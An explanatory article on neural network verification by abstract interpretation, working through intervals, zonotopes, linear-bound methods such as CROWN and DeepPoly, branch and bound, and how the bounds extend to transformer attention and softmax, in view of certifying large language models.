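# Can abstract interpretation certify the safety of large language models?

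## What is a certificate for a neural network?

A certificate for a neural network is a mathematical proof that the trained network behaves in a required way on every input from a given set. The field that tries to produce such proofs is called neural network verification. Both the field and its most widely used method, abstract interpretation, grew out of program verification. In abstract interpretation, a verifier passes a whole region of inputs through the network at once and computes a region that is certain to contain every output. Researchers have produced certificates this way for aircraft controllers, image classifiers and small text models. Large language models are neural networks too, so the same definitions apply to them in principle, but it is much less clear whether the method works for them in practice.

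### The statement to be proved

A neural network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. It consists of layers, and in the simplest networks there are only two sorts. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by constants (the weights), adds up the results and adds further constants (the biases). Training sets these constants, and their total is the network's number of parameters. A nonlinear layer then applies a simple fixed function to each number separately. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Without such functions in between, a stack of linear layers would collapse into one linear layer. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives about the smallest possible specimen, with one input and one output:

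f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1)

For x = 1 the output is 3, and for x = −2 it is 0. Larger networks have thousands or billions of these units, called neurons, and each takes its inputs from the previous layer.

What could anyone prove about such a function? Not that it does its job. As Albarghouthi points out, nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise cats correctly in a picture or to translate English correctly into Hindi, and that is the whole reason for training a network on those tasks instead of writing a program. So verification settles for narrower properties that do have a definition. A specification consists of a set X of inputs and a condition P on the outputs, and the verification problem is to show that

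for all x in X, the output f(x) satisfies P.

For the tiny network above, one specification is "for every x between −1 and 1, the output is at most 3". The certificate is that 2x + 1 lies between −1 and 3 on that interval, so applying ReLU gives an output between 0 and 3. A more useful specification, for a network that helps pilots avoid collisions, is that it advises turning right whenever another aircraft approaches from the left.

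Testing checks the same condition P, but only on individual inputs. A million passed tests between −1 and 1 leave infinitely many numbers in that range unchecked. With five input variables, a grid of 100 values per variable needs ten billion runs and still has gaps. These gaps matter because a neural network's output can change sharply between nearby inputs. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces a dashboard-camera picture in which recolouring one pixel changes the network's classification from a red traffic light to a green one. Ordinary test photographs would almost never include that altered picture.

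Failures of this sort have made local robustness the most studied property in the field. Its input set is a small neighbourhood of a given input x, and its condition is that the network makes the same decision for every input in that set. For example, the network must still classify a picture as a red light when the brightness of each pixel changes by up to 1/255. The certified radius is the largest perturbation size for which a verifier can prove local robustness. It is a lower bound on the network's true tolerance. If an attacker finds a perturbation that causes a misclassification, its size is an upper bound.

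A local certificate for one photograph covers only that photograph's neighbourhood, not the next photograph. Global properties, which are not tied to a sample input, would give stronger guarantees. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) explains that they are hard to formulate for images and language, where a single input number has no clear meaning. In the collision-avoidance network, each input describes the state of the aircraft, so a rule like "from the left, turn right" is possible. Robustness also does not imply quality, because a classifier that gives every picture the same label is perfectly robust.

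### Proved, refuted or unknown

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and tries to determine whether the network satisfies the specification. It is sound if it reports a proof only when the specification holds. For example, a sound verifier will never report a proof that max(0, 2x + 1) is at most 2 for all x between −1 and 1, because x = 1 gives 3. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves or disproves the specification.

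Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Achieving both soundness and completeness is hard. Singh and colleagues note that verifying neural networks is undecidable in general. A complete procedure exists for verifying the robustness of plain ReLU networks, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Many practical verifiers therefore keep soundness and give up completeness, which leaves three possible answers.

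A network with two ReLU neurons is enough to produce all three. Let g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the absolute value of x, and let x range from −1 to 1. Suppose the verifier bounds each neuron separately and also tests a few inputs. Each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2.

- "g(x) is at most 2.5" comes out as proved, because 2 is below 2.5.
- "g(x) is at most 0.5" comes out as refuted, because x = 1 gives 1. This input is a counterexample, and anyone can check it by running the network once.
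- "g(x) is at most 1.5" comes out as unknown. The claim is true, since g never exceeds 1, but the computed bound of 2 is too loose to show it, and no counterexample exists to be found.

The bound is loose because the verifier treats the neurons separately and loses the fact that they are never positive at the same time. A complete verifier could recover this fact by splitting the input range at zero. On each half, one neuron is exactly 0, so the sum is at most 1 and the proof succeeds. An "unknown" result therefore reflects the verifier's bounds at least as much as the network, and it should not count as evidence of danger.

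Real tools work in much the same way. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes an intentionally minimal entrant called SuperSimple. It first searches for a counterexample by nudging the input step by step in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation. If it finds none, it computes bounds on the output. If the bounds are not tight enough, it returns "unknown".

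The competition's scoring reflects how much the field values soundness. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong result loses 150, so one false verdict cancels fifteen correct ones. Another entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs, optimises towards the most extreme outputs it can find, and reports a property as proved if those outputs satisfy it. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox in effect runs a very thorough test, which could still miss a violation among inputs its search did not reach.

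### From the rule of signs to networks

Abstract interpretation is decades older than its use on neural networks. Cousot and Cousot (1977) proposed it in *Abstract interpretation* as a general account of static analysis, which establishes facts about a computer program without running it on every input. Their introductory example is the rule of signs. We can tell that −1515 × 17 is negative without multiplying, because a negative number times a positive one is negative. This calculation replaces the numbers with their signs, a much smaller set of values, and its result is still true of the original numbers.

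Such rules are easy to get slightly wrong. If zero counts as positive, the rule that positive times negative is negative fails, because 0 × −1 is 0. Cousot's *A Formal Introduction to Abstract Interpretation* uses this mistake as an example of an unsound rule. Changing the result to "either sign" makes the rule sound but much less informative, and this trade-off between soundness and precision recurs throughout abstract interpretation.

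Intervals keep more information than signs. If x lies between 2 and 3, and y lies between −1 and 4, then x + y lies between 1 and 7 and x × y lies between −3 and 12. A few operations on the endpoints give bounds that hold for infinitely many pairs of numbers. But interval arithmetic can lose information when the same quantity appears twice. It gives x − x a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. The same loss produced the "unknown" above.

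The method extends to long computations because sound rules can be chained. If the rule for each operation returns a shape containing every possible result of that operation, the final shape contains every possible result of the whole chain. A verifier thus needs one sound rule per type of operation, and can reuse these rules for new networks built from the same operations. Albarghouthi traces this approach back to Alan Turing, who in 1949 proved a small factorial program correct by proving a lemma for every instruction and combining the lemmas.

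Neural networks typically have no loops, so the analysis goes through the layers once, from front to back. This makes them easier to analyze than ordinary programs in one respect, but they also have a very large number of nonlinear steps, as Singh and colleagues stress, and most of these can loosen the bounds. Much of the research since has focused on shapes that lose less precision than intervals, such as zonotopes and regions between linear bounds.

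### What a language model computes

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 250 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens. A language model then looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector of numbers that represents it. In Solar Open 2, the vectors that pass through the layers have 4,096 entries. The input is now numerical, so the definitions above apply.

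The vectors go through a stack of transformer layers (48 in Solar Open 2), each with two main parts. The first, attention, lets the vector at one position take in information from other positions. For each position, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, all linear functions of the current vector. It multiplies the query at one position with the keys at the positions it can draw on, which gives one score per position. Softmax then converts the scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer uses these weights to take a weighted average of the values. (Some recent models, including Solar Open 2, replace softmax attention in some of their layers with a linear variant that needs less compute.) The second part is a small feed-forward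 network, which applies linear maps with a nonlinearity between them to each position separately.

Layer normalisation keeps the numbers in a manageable range. In its standard form, it subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides the result by their standard deviation. A verifier must therefore handle division by a quantity that depends on the input. It must also handle attention, which multiplies two input-dependent quantities together, and softmax, which uses exponentials. These operations are neither linear nor ReLUs, so each needs its own sound rule.

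After the last layer, one more linear map produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The system picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of 300 tokens takes about 300 passes. Generating text therefore involves a loop, which a plain network lacks. Because of this loop, "the output f(x)" can mean either the scores from one pass or the complete reply, and a specification has to define which.

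### From thirteen thousand parameters to 2.8 trillion

The rule about turning right belongs to ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks that is the standard small example in verification. Ladner and colleagues still include it in the 2026 competition, with 10 properties over 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Although the networks are small, the first verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 rules allow 116 seconds per property.

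Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, is at the other end. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release on 5 November, and People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls it the world's largest open-source model by parameter count. "Open" means anyone can download the parameters, which abstract interpretation needs because it works on the network's inner operations. Moonshot AI's model page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the dimensions in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card should apply to it too.

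| | ACAS Xu (one network) | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 13,000 | 2.8 trillion |
| Layers | 6 | 93 |
| Numbers going in | 5 | 7,168 per token, for up to 1,048,576 tokens |
| Numbers coming out | 5 | about 160,000 per pass |

The ratio of parameters is about 215 million to one. That comparison is a little unfair to the verifiers, because the same competition also includes problems on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of those problems alter only a single pixel. Kimi K3 is still about 20,000 times larger than that classifier. Only 104 billion of its parameters act on any one token, but which ones act depends on the token and its context, so a proof over a whole set of inputs may have to cover many different selections.

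The number of possible inputs grows even faster than the model. With a vocabulary of 160,000, there are about 10^520 possible prompts of exactly 100 tokens. Testing can cover only a negligible fraction of them, so a proof that covered them all would be very useful. A large parameter count alone does not rule out such a proof. For a single linear layer with a trillion weights, a verifier could compute the exact range of every output over a box of inputs with little more computation than running the layer. The difficulty comes from the nonlinear steps between the linear ones, and from how the bounds change over many of those steps.

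## How does abstract interpretation prove something about a network?

Most of the work in abstract interpretation therefore goes into handling the ReLUs. Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) showed in *AI2* that the method can prove properties of realistic kinds of network. They took a picture of a handwritten 8 in which 84 pixels were already close to full brightness, and asked whether the network would still classify it as an 8 if each of those pixels became brighter by any amount, independently of the others. At ordinary computer precision there are more than 10^1154 such pictures. Their tool enclosed all of them in one geometric shape, carried the shape through the layers, and found that every point in the final shape gave the label 8.

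A verifier of this kind needs two things. One is an abstract domain, the family of shapes it may use. The other is an abstract operation for each type of layer, which is the rule that carries a shape through that layer. Write γ(a) for the set of points inside a shape a. An abstract operation T for a layer f is sound if

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(T(a)) for every shape a,

which means that the new shape contains every value the layer can produce from the old one. The verifier covers the input set with a shape, applies the operations in order and checks whether the last shape lies entirely within the allowed outputs. If it does, that is the certificate. If part of it sticks out, the answer is "unknown".

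One small network is enough to compare the main domains. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and it computes

y1 = x1 + x2, y2 = x1 − x2, o = ReLU(y1) + ReLU(y2).

Both y1 and y2 can be anything from −2 to 2, so both ReLU neurons are unstable. We can work out the true range of o by hand. If y1 and y2 are both positive, o is 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, o equals that one, so it is also at most 2. If neither is positive, o is 0. So o lies between 0 and 2, and the claims "o is at most 3.5" and "o is at most 2.5" are both true. How many of these claims a verifier can prove depends on the shapes it uses.

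### Intervals

The simplest domain is the box, which gives each neuron only a lower and an upper limit. For a linear layer y = w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b, the verifier computes the lower limit of y using the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. It does the reverse for the upper limit of y. ReLU turns an input range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

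In the example, y1 and y2 both get the range [−2, 2]. After ReLU, each has the range [0, 2]. Adding them gives o the range [0, 4], which proves neither claim.

The verifier has again treated the two neurons separately. The pairs (y1, y2) that can occur form a diamond, and the box around the diamond has twice its area. An output of 4 would require (2, 2), a corner of the box that no input reaches.

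Interval analysis takes very little computation. For a layer with n inputs and n outputs, the verifier uses each of the n² weights about twice, so the analysis takes about as much work as running the layer twice. Singh and colleagues note that many verifiers try intervals first and use more computationally demanding domains only for what intervals can't prove. Intervals are also more likely to succeed when the input set is small. In an example from their monograph, intervals fail to prove robustness when each input may move by 0.3, but would succeed at 0.15.

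### Zonotopes

A zonotope writes every neuron as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols:

x = a0 + a1·ε1 + … + ap·εp, with each ε between −1 and 1.

The range of x is a0 plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of the other coefficients. This is better than a box because different neurons can share symbols, so their values vary together.

The rule for a linear layer is to do the arithmetic on these expressions term by term. Nothing gets lost. In the example x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2, so

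y1 = ε1 + ε2 and y2 = ε1 − ε2.

Together these two expressions describe exactly the diamond.

ReLU is harder, because applying it to a zonotope does not generally give another zonotope. AI2, a tool by Gehr and colleagues, splits the zonotope into a part where the neuron's input is at least 0 and a part where it is negative. It leaves the first part unchanged, sets the neuron's value to 0 in the second, and then covers both results with one new zonotope. This loses precision twice, because the two parts are usually not zonotopes either and must first be covered themselves. To reduce the loss, AI2 can keep several zonotopes, up to a fixed limit (128 in the largest setting tested), and merge them only when they exceed that limit.

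Even so, AI2 was a large advance over earlier tools, which translated the whole network into a system of constraints and gave it to a solver. Albarghouthi calls this approach constraint-based verification. It is complete but slow. On fully connected networks with 1,200 neurons or more, AI2 needed a few minutes where the constraint solver Reluplex needed hours. AI2 also handled convolutional image classifiers, the largest with 53,000 neurons. Gehr and colleagues illustrate the precision AI2 gives up with an example in which the first output can never be negative. Their final zonotope includes points where it is negative, so AI2 cannot prove this property.

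The next tool from the same group, DeepZ, dropped the cutting. Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), gave a direct formula for ReLU. If the input y of a neuron has the range [l, u] with l below 0 and u above 0, set

λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −u·l/(2(u − l)),

and let the output be

z = λ·y + μ + μ·ε_new,

where ε_new is a noise symbol that appears nowhere else yet. In a plot of output against input, this is a parallelogram between two lines of slope λ, and the graph of ReLU lies inside it. Other slopes would be sound as well, but this one gives the smallest area. If the neuron is stable there is nothing to approximate: the output is y when l is at least 0, and it is 0 when u is at most 0.

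With l = −2 and u = 2, both λ and μ are 0.5. The two neurons become

ReLU(y1): 0.5·ε1 + 0.5·ε2 + 0.5 + 0.5·ε3
ReLU(y2): 0.5·ε1 − 0.5·ε2 + 0.5 + 0.5·ε4

and their sum is

o = 1 + ε1 + 0.5·ε3 + 0.5·ε4.

The symbol ε2 cancels, which could not happen with intervals. The range of o is 1 ± 2, or [−1, 3], which is enough to prove that o is at most 3.5.

The lower limit is worse, though. Intervals gave 0, but the zonotope gives −1 because the parallelogram extends below zero on the left, allowing outputs down to −1 at y = −2. Since both analyses are sound, a verifier that runs both can keep the tighter limit at each end and obtain [0, 3].

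Each unstable neuron adds a symbol, and every later neuron may need a coefficient for it. With p symbols, a linear layer of n neurons takes about n²·p multiplications and each ReLU takes about p. Singh and colleagues found that DeepZ ran more slowly as the allowed perturbation grew, because more neurons became unstable.

Stable neurons, by contrast, need no new symbol. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) works through the same network with both inputs between 0 and 1. Then y1 is never negative, so its ReLU leaves it unchanged and only y2 needs a new symbol. The DeepZ formula gives o the range [0, 2.5]. The paper's calculation uses a noise term twice as wide as necessary and gives [0, 3], which is looser but still sound. The paper uses zonotopes to track two runs of a network together and bound the difference between them.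 This method verified a global form of robustness on networks with up to 500 ReLU neurons, while the previous state of the art had stopped at 15.

DeepZ also handles sigmoid and tanh, two smooth S-shaped functions that some networks use in place of ReLU. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a mathematically correct bound can come out slightly wrong in a program. DeepZ rounds its lower limits down and its upper limits up to stay sound. On an image classifier with 88,500 hidden neurons, trained to be easy to verify, it proved 97% of the robustness properties tested, taking 133 seconds each on average.

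### Linear bounds

Two groups published nearly the same improvement within a few months of each other. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, and *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly. Both methods bound each neuron between two linear functions of the neurons before it and also keep an interval for its value.

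For a linear layer the two functions coincide, since the layer's own equation is already linear. For a ReLU with l below 0 and u above 0, the bounds are

α·y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

This is sound because the ReLU graph lies between the two lines. The upper line joins the ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and since the graph bends only upwards, it never rises above that line. The lower line never rises above the graph, because α·y is at most y when y is positive and at most 0 when y is negative.

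The lines by themselves do not give a number. To get one, the verifier starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each neuron by its bound until only inputs are left. For an upper bound it replaces a neuron with a positive coefficient by its upper line and a neuron with a negative coefficient by its lower line. For a lower bound it does the opposite. In the example the upper line for y1 is 0.5·y1 + 1, and likewise for y2, so

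o ≤ (0.5·y1 + 1) + (0.5·y2 + 1)
= 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 2
= x1 + 2
≤ 3.

With α = 0, both lower lines are 0, so o is at least 0. The range is [0, 3], which is better than the zonotope's. This range proves that o is at most 3.5, but not that o is at most 2.5.

The order of the steps matters because the verifier gets a tighter bound by keeping x2 in the formula until it cancels. If it had substituted 2 for each ReLU straight away, the result would have been 4 again. Singh and colleagues make this comparison in the DeepPoly paper, whose running example begins with the same two neurons.

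Keeping the formula also helps when the specification compares two outputs, as local robustness does. Suppose the network has a second output q = ReLU(y1) − ReLU(y2) and the claim is that q never exceeds o. Linear bounds put o in [0, 3] and q in [−2, 2], and because these ranges overlap, they don't prove the claim. But o − q is 2·ReLU(y2), and the lower line shows that this is at least 0. DeepPoly therefore treats the difference of two scores as an extra neuron and bounds it directly.

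The tightness of the bound depends on α. In the example, α = 0 gives a lower limit of 0 for o, α = 0.5 gives −1 and α = 1 gives −2. The value 0.5 makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, which is why it gives the same range as the zonotope. An earlier method called Fast-Lin always used parallel lines, and Zhang and colleagues showed that it is a special case of CROWN. By choosing the slope separately for each neuron, they improved on Fast-Lin's certified radii by up to 26%. DeepPoly uses 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines, so it picks 0 when u is at most −l. No such rule is best for every specification. A later version of CROWN, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, which changes each one a little in the direction that tightens the final bound. The search can stop at any time, because every α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound.

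Keeping both lower lines, 0 and y, for each neuron would be tighter still. Together with the upper line, they form a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU graph. But when the verifier works backwards, a sum of two ReLUs with two lower lines each has four possible lower bounds, and a sum of p of them has 2^p. DeepPoly and CROWN keep only one lower line per neuron to avoid this growth.

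CROWN could also handle functions other than ReLU, as long as two lines enclosed the function on the relevant range. Zhang and colleagues derived such lines for sigmoid, tanh and arctan, and computed a certified radius for a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. (Attention and softmax also need enclosing functions, but they take several inputs at once.) DeepPoly was the first to prove robustness to rotating a picture, which it did by dividing the range of angles into small pieces.

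Tracing the bounds back to the input takes the most computation. One neuron requires about n²·L operations, where n is the width of the widest layer and L is the number of layers, so a layer of n neurons requires about n³·L. A verifier can save time by stopping the substitution after a few layers and using intervals from there, but this makes the bounds somewhat less precise.

| Domain | Range for o | Cost of a linear layer | Cost of one unstable ReLU |
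|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 4] | about 2n² | constant |
| Zonotopes | [−1, 3] | about n²·p | about p |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | [0, 3] | about n³·L | constant |

A layer of 1,000 neurons in a 10-layer network, with 5,000 noise symbols, requires roughly 2 million multiplications for intervals, 5 billion for zonotopes and 10 billion for linear bounds. Modern hardware can handle this, especially since the verifier can process the neurons of a layer in parallel.

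General polyhedra, which allow any number of linear constraints linking any neurons, would find the exact range [0, 2] here. But the computation needed for their most precise ReLU rule grows exponentially, which makes them infeasible for large networks.

### Proof by cases

None of the three methods can prove that o is at most 2.5, and a better choice of α would not help, because α affects only the lower line. When x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, y1 and y2 are both 1, so o is 2. But the upper line allows each ReLU to be as high as 1.5 at that point, which allows o to be 3. The full triangle has the same upper line, so it gives the same limit. A verifier can't prove an upper bound below 3 as long as it relaxes each ReLU on its own over the range [−2, 2].

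As with the absolute value, we can solve this by splitting each ReLU's input range at zero. Each ReLU is then linear within each case and needs no relaxation. Checking three cases is enough to prove the claim.

- If y1 ≤ 0, then ReLU(y1) is 0 and o = ReLU(y2), which is at most 2.
- If y1 ≥ 0 and y2 ≥ 0, then o = y1 + y2 = 2·x1, which is at most 2.
- If y1 ≥ 0 and y2 ≤ 0, then o = y1 = x1 + x2, which is at most 2.

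Every input falls under at least one of these cases, so o is at most 2, and the certificate for 2.5 follows. This procedure is called branch and bound. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes how it runs in practice. The verifier keeps a pool of undecided cases. It takes one out, chooses a neuron to split, and computes new bounds for the two halves. It returns a half to the pool unless the new bounds prove it. The verifier stops when the pool is empty or time runs out.

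For ReLU networks, this makes the method complete in principle, because no relaxation is needed once every unstable neuron has been split. Each split turns an undecided case into two, so k unstable neurons can lead to 2^k cases. The example had two unstable neurons but needed only three of the four possible cases, because the case y1 ≤ 0 was settled without splitting y2. The case y1 ≥ 0 needed the second split. With y2 unsplit, the bound there is y1 + 0.5·y2 + 1, which reaches 3 at x1 = x2 = 1, so the first split alone did not improve the overall bound. Twenty unstable neurons can produce about a million cases, and 300 can produce about 2·10^90.

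So the verifier needs to finish cases early, and whether it can depends partly on which neuron it splits. One common rule quickly estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound and picks the split with the highest estimate. A more careful rule computes the bounds for the best few candidates before choosing.

The result also depends on how the verifier uses the information from a split. When y1 and y2 are both at least 0, o equals 2·x1. Over the whole square of inputs, 2·x1 goes down to −2, which is a worse lower limit than the 0 from before the split. The inputs that cause this fall outside the case, but plain CROWN can't exclude them. Linear programming solvers can, because they accept constraints like y1 ≥ 0 directly, and branch and bound relied on them for years. However, they are slow on large networks and hard to run on graphics processors.

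Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to put the constraints into the linear bounds themselves. (They introduce the problem with the same pair of neurons, x + y and x − y.) To bound o from below in this case, the verifier subtracts a multiple of each quantity known to be non-negative:

o ≥ 2·x1 − β1·y1 − β2·y2, for any β1 and β2 that are at least 0.

Within the case, the subtraction can only lower the value, so any lower limit for the right-hand side is also a lower limit for o. With β1 = β2 = 1, the right-hand side is 2·x1 − (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2), which is 0 for all inputs, so the lower limit is back at 0. As with the slopes, the verifier tunes the multipliers by gradient ascent, and every allowed value gives a sound limit.

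The multipliers can also let the verifier detect cases that contain no inputs. Suppose x1 lay between 0.5 and 1. Both neurons would still be unstable, but y1 + y2 = 2·x1 would be at least 1, so y1 and y2 could never both be negative. A verifier that ignores the constraints may keep splitting this empty case. As the multipliers grow, the lower limit for the case rises without end, so the verifier can drop it.

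Wang and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to a thousand times over branch and bound with linear programming. The tool alpha-beta-CROWN, which won the field's 2021 competition, combines adjustable slopes and multipliers with branch and bound. If the verifier stops early, the weakest bound among the remaining cases still holds for the whole input set. Wang and colleagues found that this bound was often better than those from the strongest methods that don't split.

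Instead of neurons, a verifier can split the inputs. Cutting the square of inputs into four quarters proves "o is at most 2.5" as well. In the quarter where x1 and x2 are both between 0 and 1, y1 is stable and y2 has the range [−1, 1], so linear bounds give

o ≤ (x1 + x2) + 0.5·(x1 − x2 + 1) = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5 ≤ 2.5.

The quarter below it is a mirror image, and in the two quarters on the left o is at most 1. Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019) built a tool called Charon on this idea in *Optimization and Abstraction*. Before each attempt at a proof, Charon searches the region for a counterexample. If it finds none and the proof also fails, it cuts the region in two, using the point that came closest to a violation to help decide where. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them. Halving the range of each of the five inputs to a collision-avoidance network makes 32 regions,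 but doing so for each pixel of a 784-pixel picture would make 2^784.

Functions other than ReLU also make neuron splitting harder. They may have no obvious place to split, and because a sine or a sigmoid is not linear on any interval, splitting tightens the bounds but never makes them exact. Shi and colleagues compute good split points for each function in advance and look them up in a table during verification. On a small network with sine functions and four layers of 100 neurons, this raised the share of properties proved from 4% to 60%. Their method, now part of alpha-beta-CROWN, also splits the inputs of operations that combine two quantities, such as the multiplications inside a transformer.

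## How are the bounds computed for a transformer?

Those multiplications and the softmax between them are much of the reason a transformer is harder to verify than a ReLU network, where each nonlinear step takes only one uncertain number as input. According to *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Zhouxing Shi and four co-authors published the first method for bounding all of these operations in 2020. (Shi is also a lead author of the branch-and-bound paper just described.) The 2020 method uses linear bound propagation, as CROWN does, with new linear functions for the new operations. Much of the later research has kept this approach and sought tighter functions.

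The usual test problem, from the same paper, uses a small transformer that reads a sentence from a review and produces two scores, one for "positive" and one for "negative". The verifier lets the embedding of one word move by up to a distance r and keeps the other embeddings fixed. Which real words lie within that distance is a separate question. Like DeepPoly, the verifier bounds the difference between the two scores directly, and it tries different values of r to find the certified radius.

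### How one uncertain word spreads

Suppose the sentence has 20 tokens and only the seventh can change. In the first layer, that token's query, key and value are uncertain, while those of the other tokens are fixed. The layer computes 400 scores, one for each query-key pair, and 39 of them involve the seventh token. In 38 of these, only the query or the key is uncertain. Multiplying by a fixed number is linear, so the verifier loses no precision. Only the score of the seventh token with itself multiplies two uncertain quantities.

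The second layer is much worse. Every position gave some weight to the seventh token, so all 20 vectors leaving the first layer are uncertain, and all 400 scores now multiply an uncertain query by an uncertain key. Huang and colleagues observed this in their experiments, where a change to one token reached every position from the second layer on. (Their models classify text and let each position draw on all the others. In a model that generates text, each position draws only on itself and earlier ones, so the change would spread only to later positions.)

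Each score is a sum of products. The attention layers in Huang and colleagues' models have a hidden size of 256, and each layer runs four attention computations, called heads, in parallel. If the heads share the 256 numbers equally, one score takes 64 multiplications, and the 400 scores in each of a layer's four heads take 400 × 4 × 64 = 102,400 in total. In the first layer, 256 of these multiply two uncertain numbers, but in the second layer all of them do, and the weighted averages of the values add another 102,400 such multiplications.

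### Bounding a product

The basic problem is therefore to enclose x·y between two linear functions when both x and y are uncertain. Take x between 1 and 3 and y between 2 and 4. Since x − 1 and y − 2 are never negative, their product isn't either:

(x − 1)(y − 2) ≥ 0, which rearranges to xy ≥ 2x + y − 2.

In the same way x − 1 and 4 − y are never negative, so

(x − 1)(4 − y) ≥ 0, which rearranges to xy ≤ 4x + y − 4.

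These are the bounds of the 2020 method. For x in [lx, ux] and y in [ly, uy], the general form is

ly·x + lx·y − lx·ly ≤ xy ≤ uy·x + lx·y − lx·uy.

At the midpoint, x = 2 and y = 3, the true product is 6 and the bounds are 5 and 7. The lower bound is exact wherever x = 1 or y = 2, but at the corner of the rectangle where x = 3 and y = 4, it is 8 while the true product is 12.

Starting from the other ends of the ranges gives a second pair of bounds, 4x + 3y − 12 from below and 2x + 3y − 6 from above, with the same average error. The first paper on the subject proved that no linear bound has a smaller average error over the rectangle. That error is the product of the two half-widths, here 1 × 1 = 1.

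This makes products more sensitive to wide ranges than ReLUs are. The error of a ReLU's relaxation doubles when both ends of its input range double, whereas the error for a product quadruples when the ranges of x and y both double in width. Halving the range of x halves the error on each side. The branch-and-bound method of Shi and colleagues uses this when it splits the range of an input to a multiplication. With x between 1 and 2 and y as before, the bounds at the new midpoint are 4 and 5, around a true value of 4.5. But each split tightens only the products that use that input, and there are a great many products.

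Once each product has linear bounds, the verifier traces them back to the input as before and obtains a single linear function of the uncertain embedding. The function's lowest value depends on the distance measure in the specification. Suppose the function has coefficients 3 and −4 on two entries of the embedding, and r is 0.1.

- In the ℓ1 norm the changes to all entries may add up to at most 0.1. The worst case spends everything on the entry with the larger coefficient and lowers the function by 0.4.
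- In the ℓ2 norm the limit applies to the straight-line distance, and the function can fall by 0.1 × √(3² + 4²) = 0.5.
- In the ℓ∞ norm each entry may change by 0.1 on its own, and the function can fall by 0.7.

The same r thus allows much larger perturbations in ℓ∞ than in ℓ1, especially when there are hundreds of entries, so certified radii in the three norms are not comparable.

### Bounding softmax

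With two positions to choose from, softmax gives the first one the weight

p = 1/(1 + e^d),

where d is the second score minus the first. Suppose d lies between −2 and 2. The weight falls as d grows, so it must lie between 0.12 and 0.88. These two limits are easy to compute, but they are constants and no longer tell the verifier how p depends on d.

The earlier transformer verifiers obtained linear bounds in steps. The curve of e^d bends upwards, so the chord joining its endpoints lies above it and any tangent lies below it. Adding 1 to these bounds gives linear bounds on the denominator. The reciprocal of the denominator also bends upwards, so a chord and a tangent bound it in the same way. Substituting the denominator's bounds into the reciprocal's bounds gives linear bounds on p.

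Each step is sound, but the errors build up. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) set out a version of this method in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*. At d = 0, where the true weight is 0.5, it gives a lower bound of 0.21 and an upper bound of 0.91, which is looser than the constant upper bound of 0.88. In their tests on artificial data, when the weights were usually small, the linear upper bound had an average error at least ten times that of the constant bound.

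Wei and colleagues keep the curves until the last step, then replace them with straight lines. One of their constructions takes the logarithm of the weight, which is −log(1 + e^d) in the example and bends downwards. Applying a chord of the exponential function to this curve gives an upper bound on p that also bends downwards, so any tangent to that bound lies above it and is a sound linear upper bound on p. A similar construction gives a lower bound. At d = 0 the new bounds are 0.32 and 0.67, less than half as far apart as the old ones.

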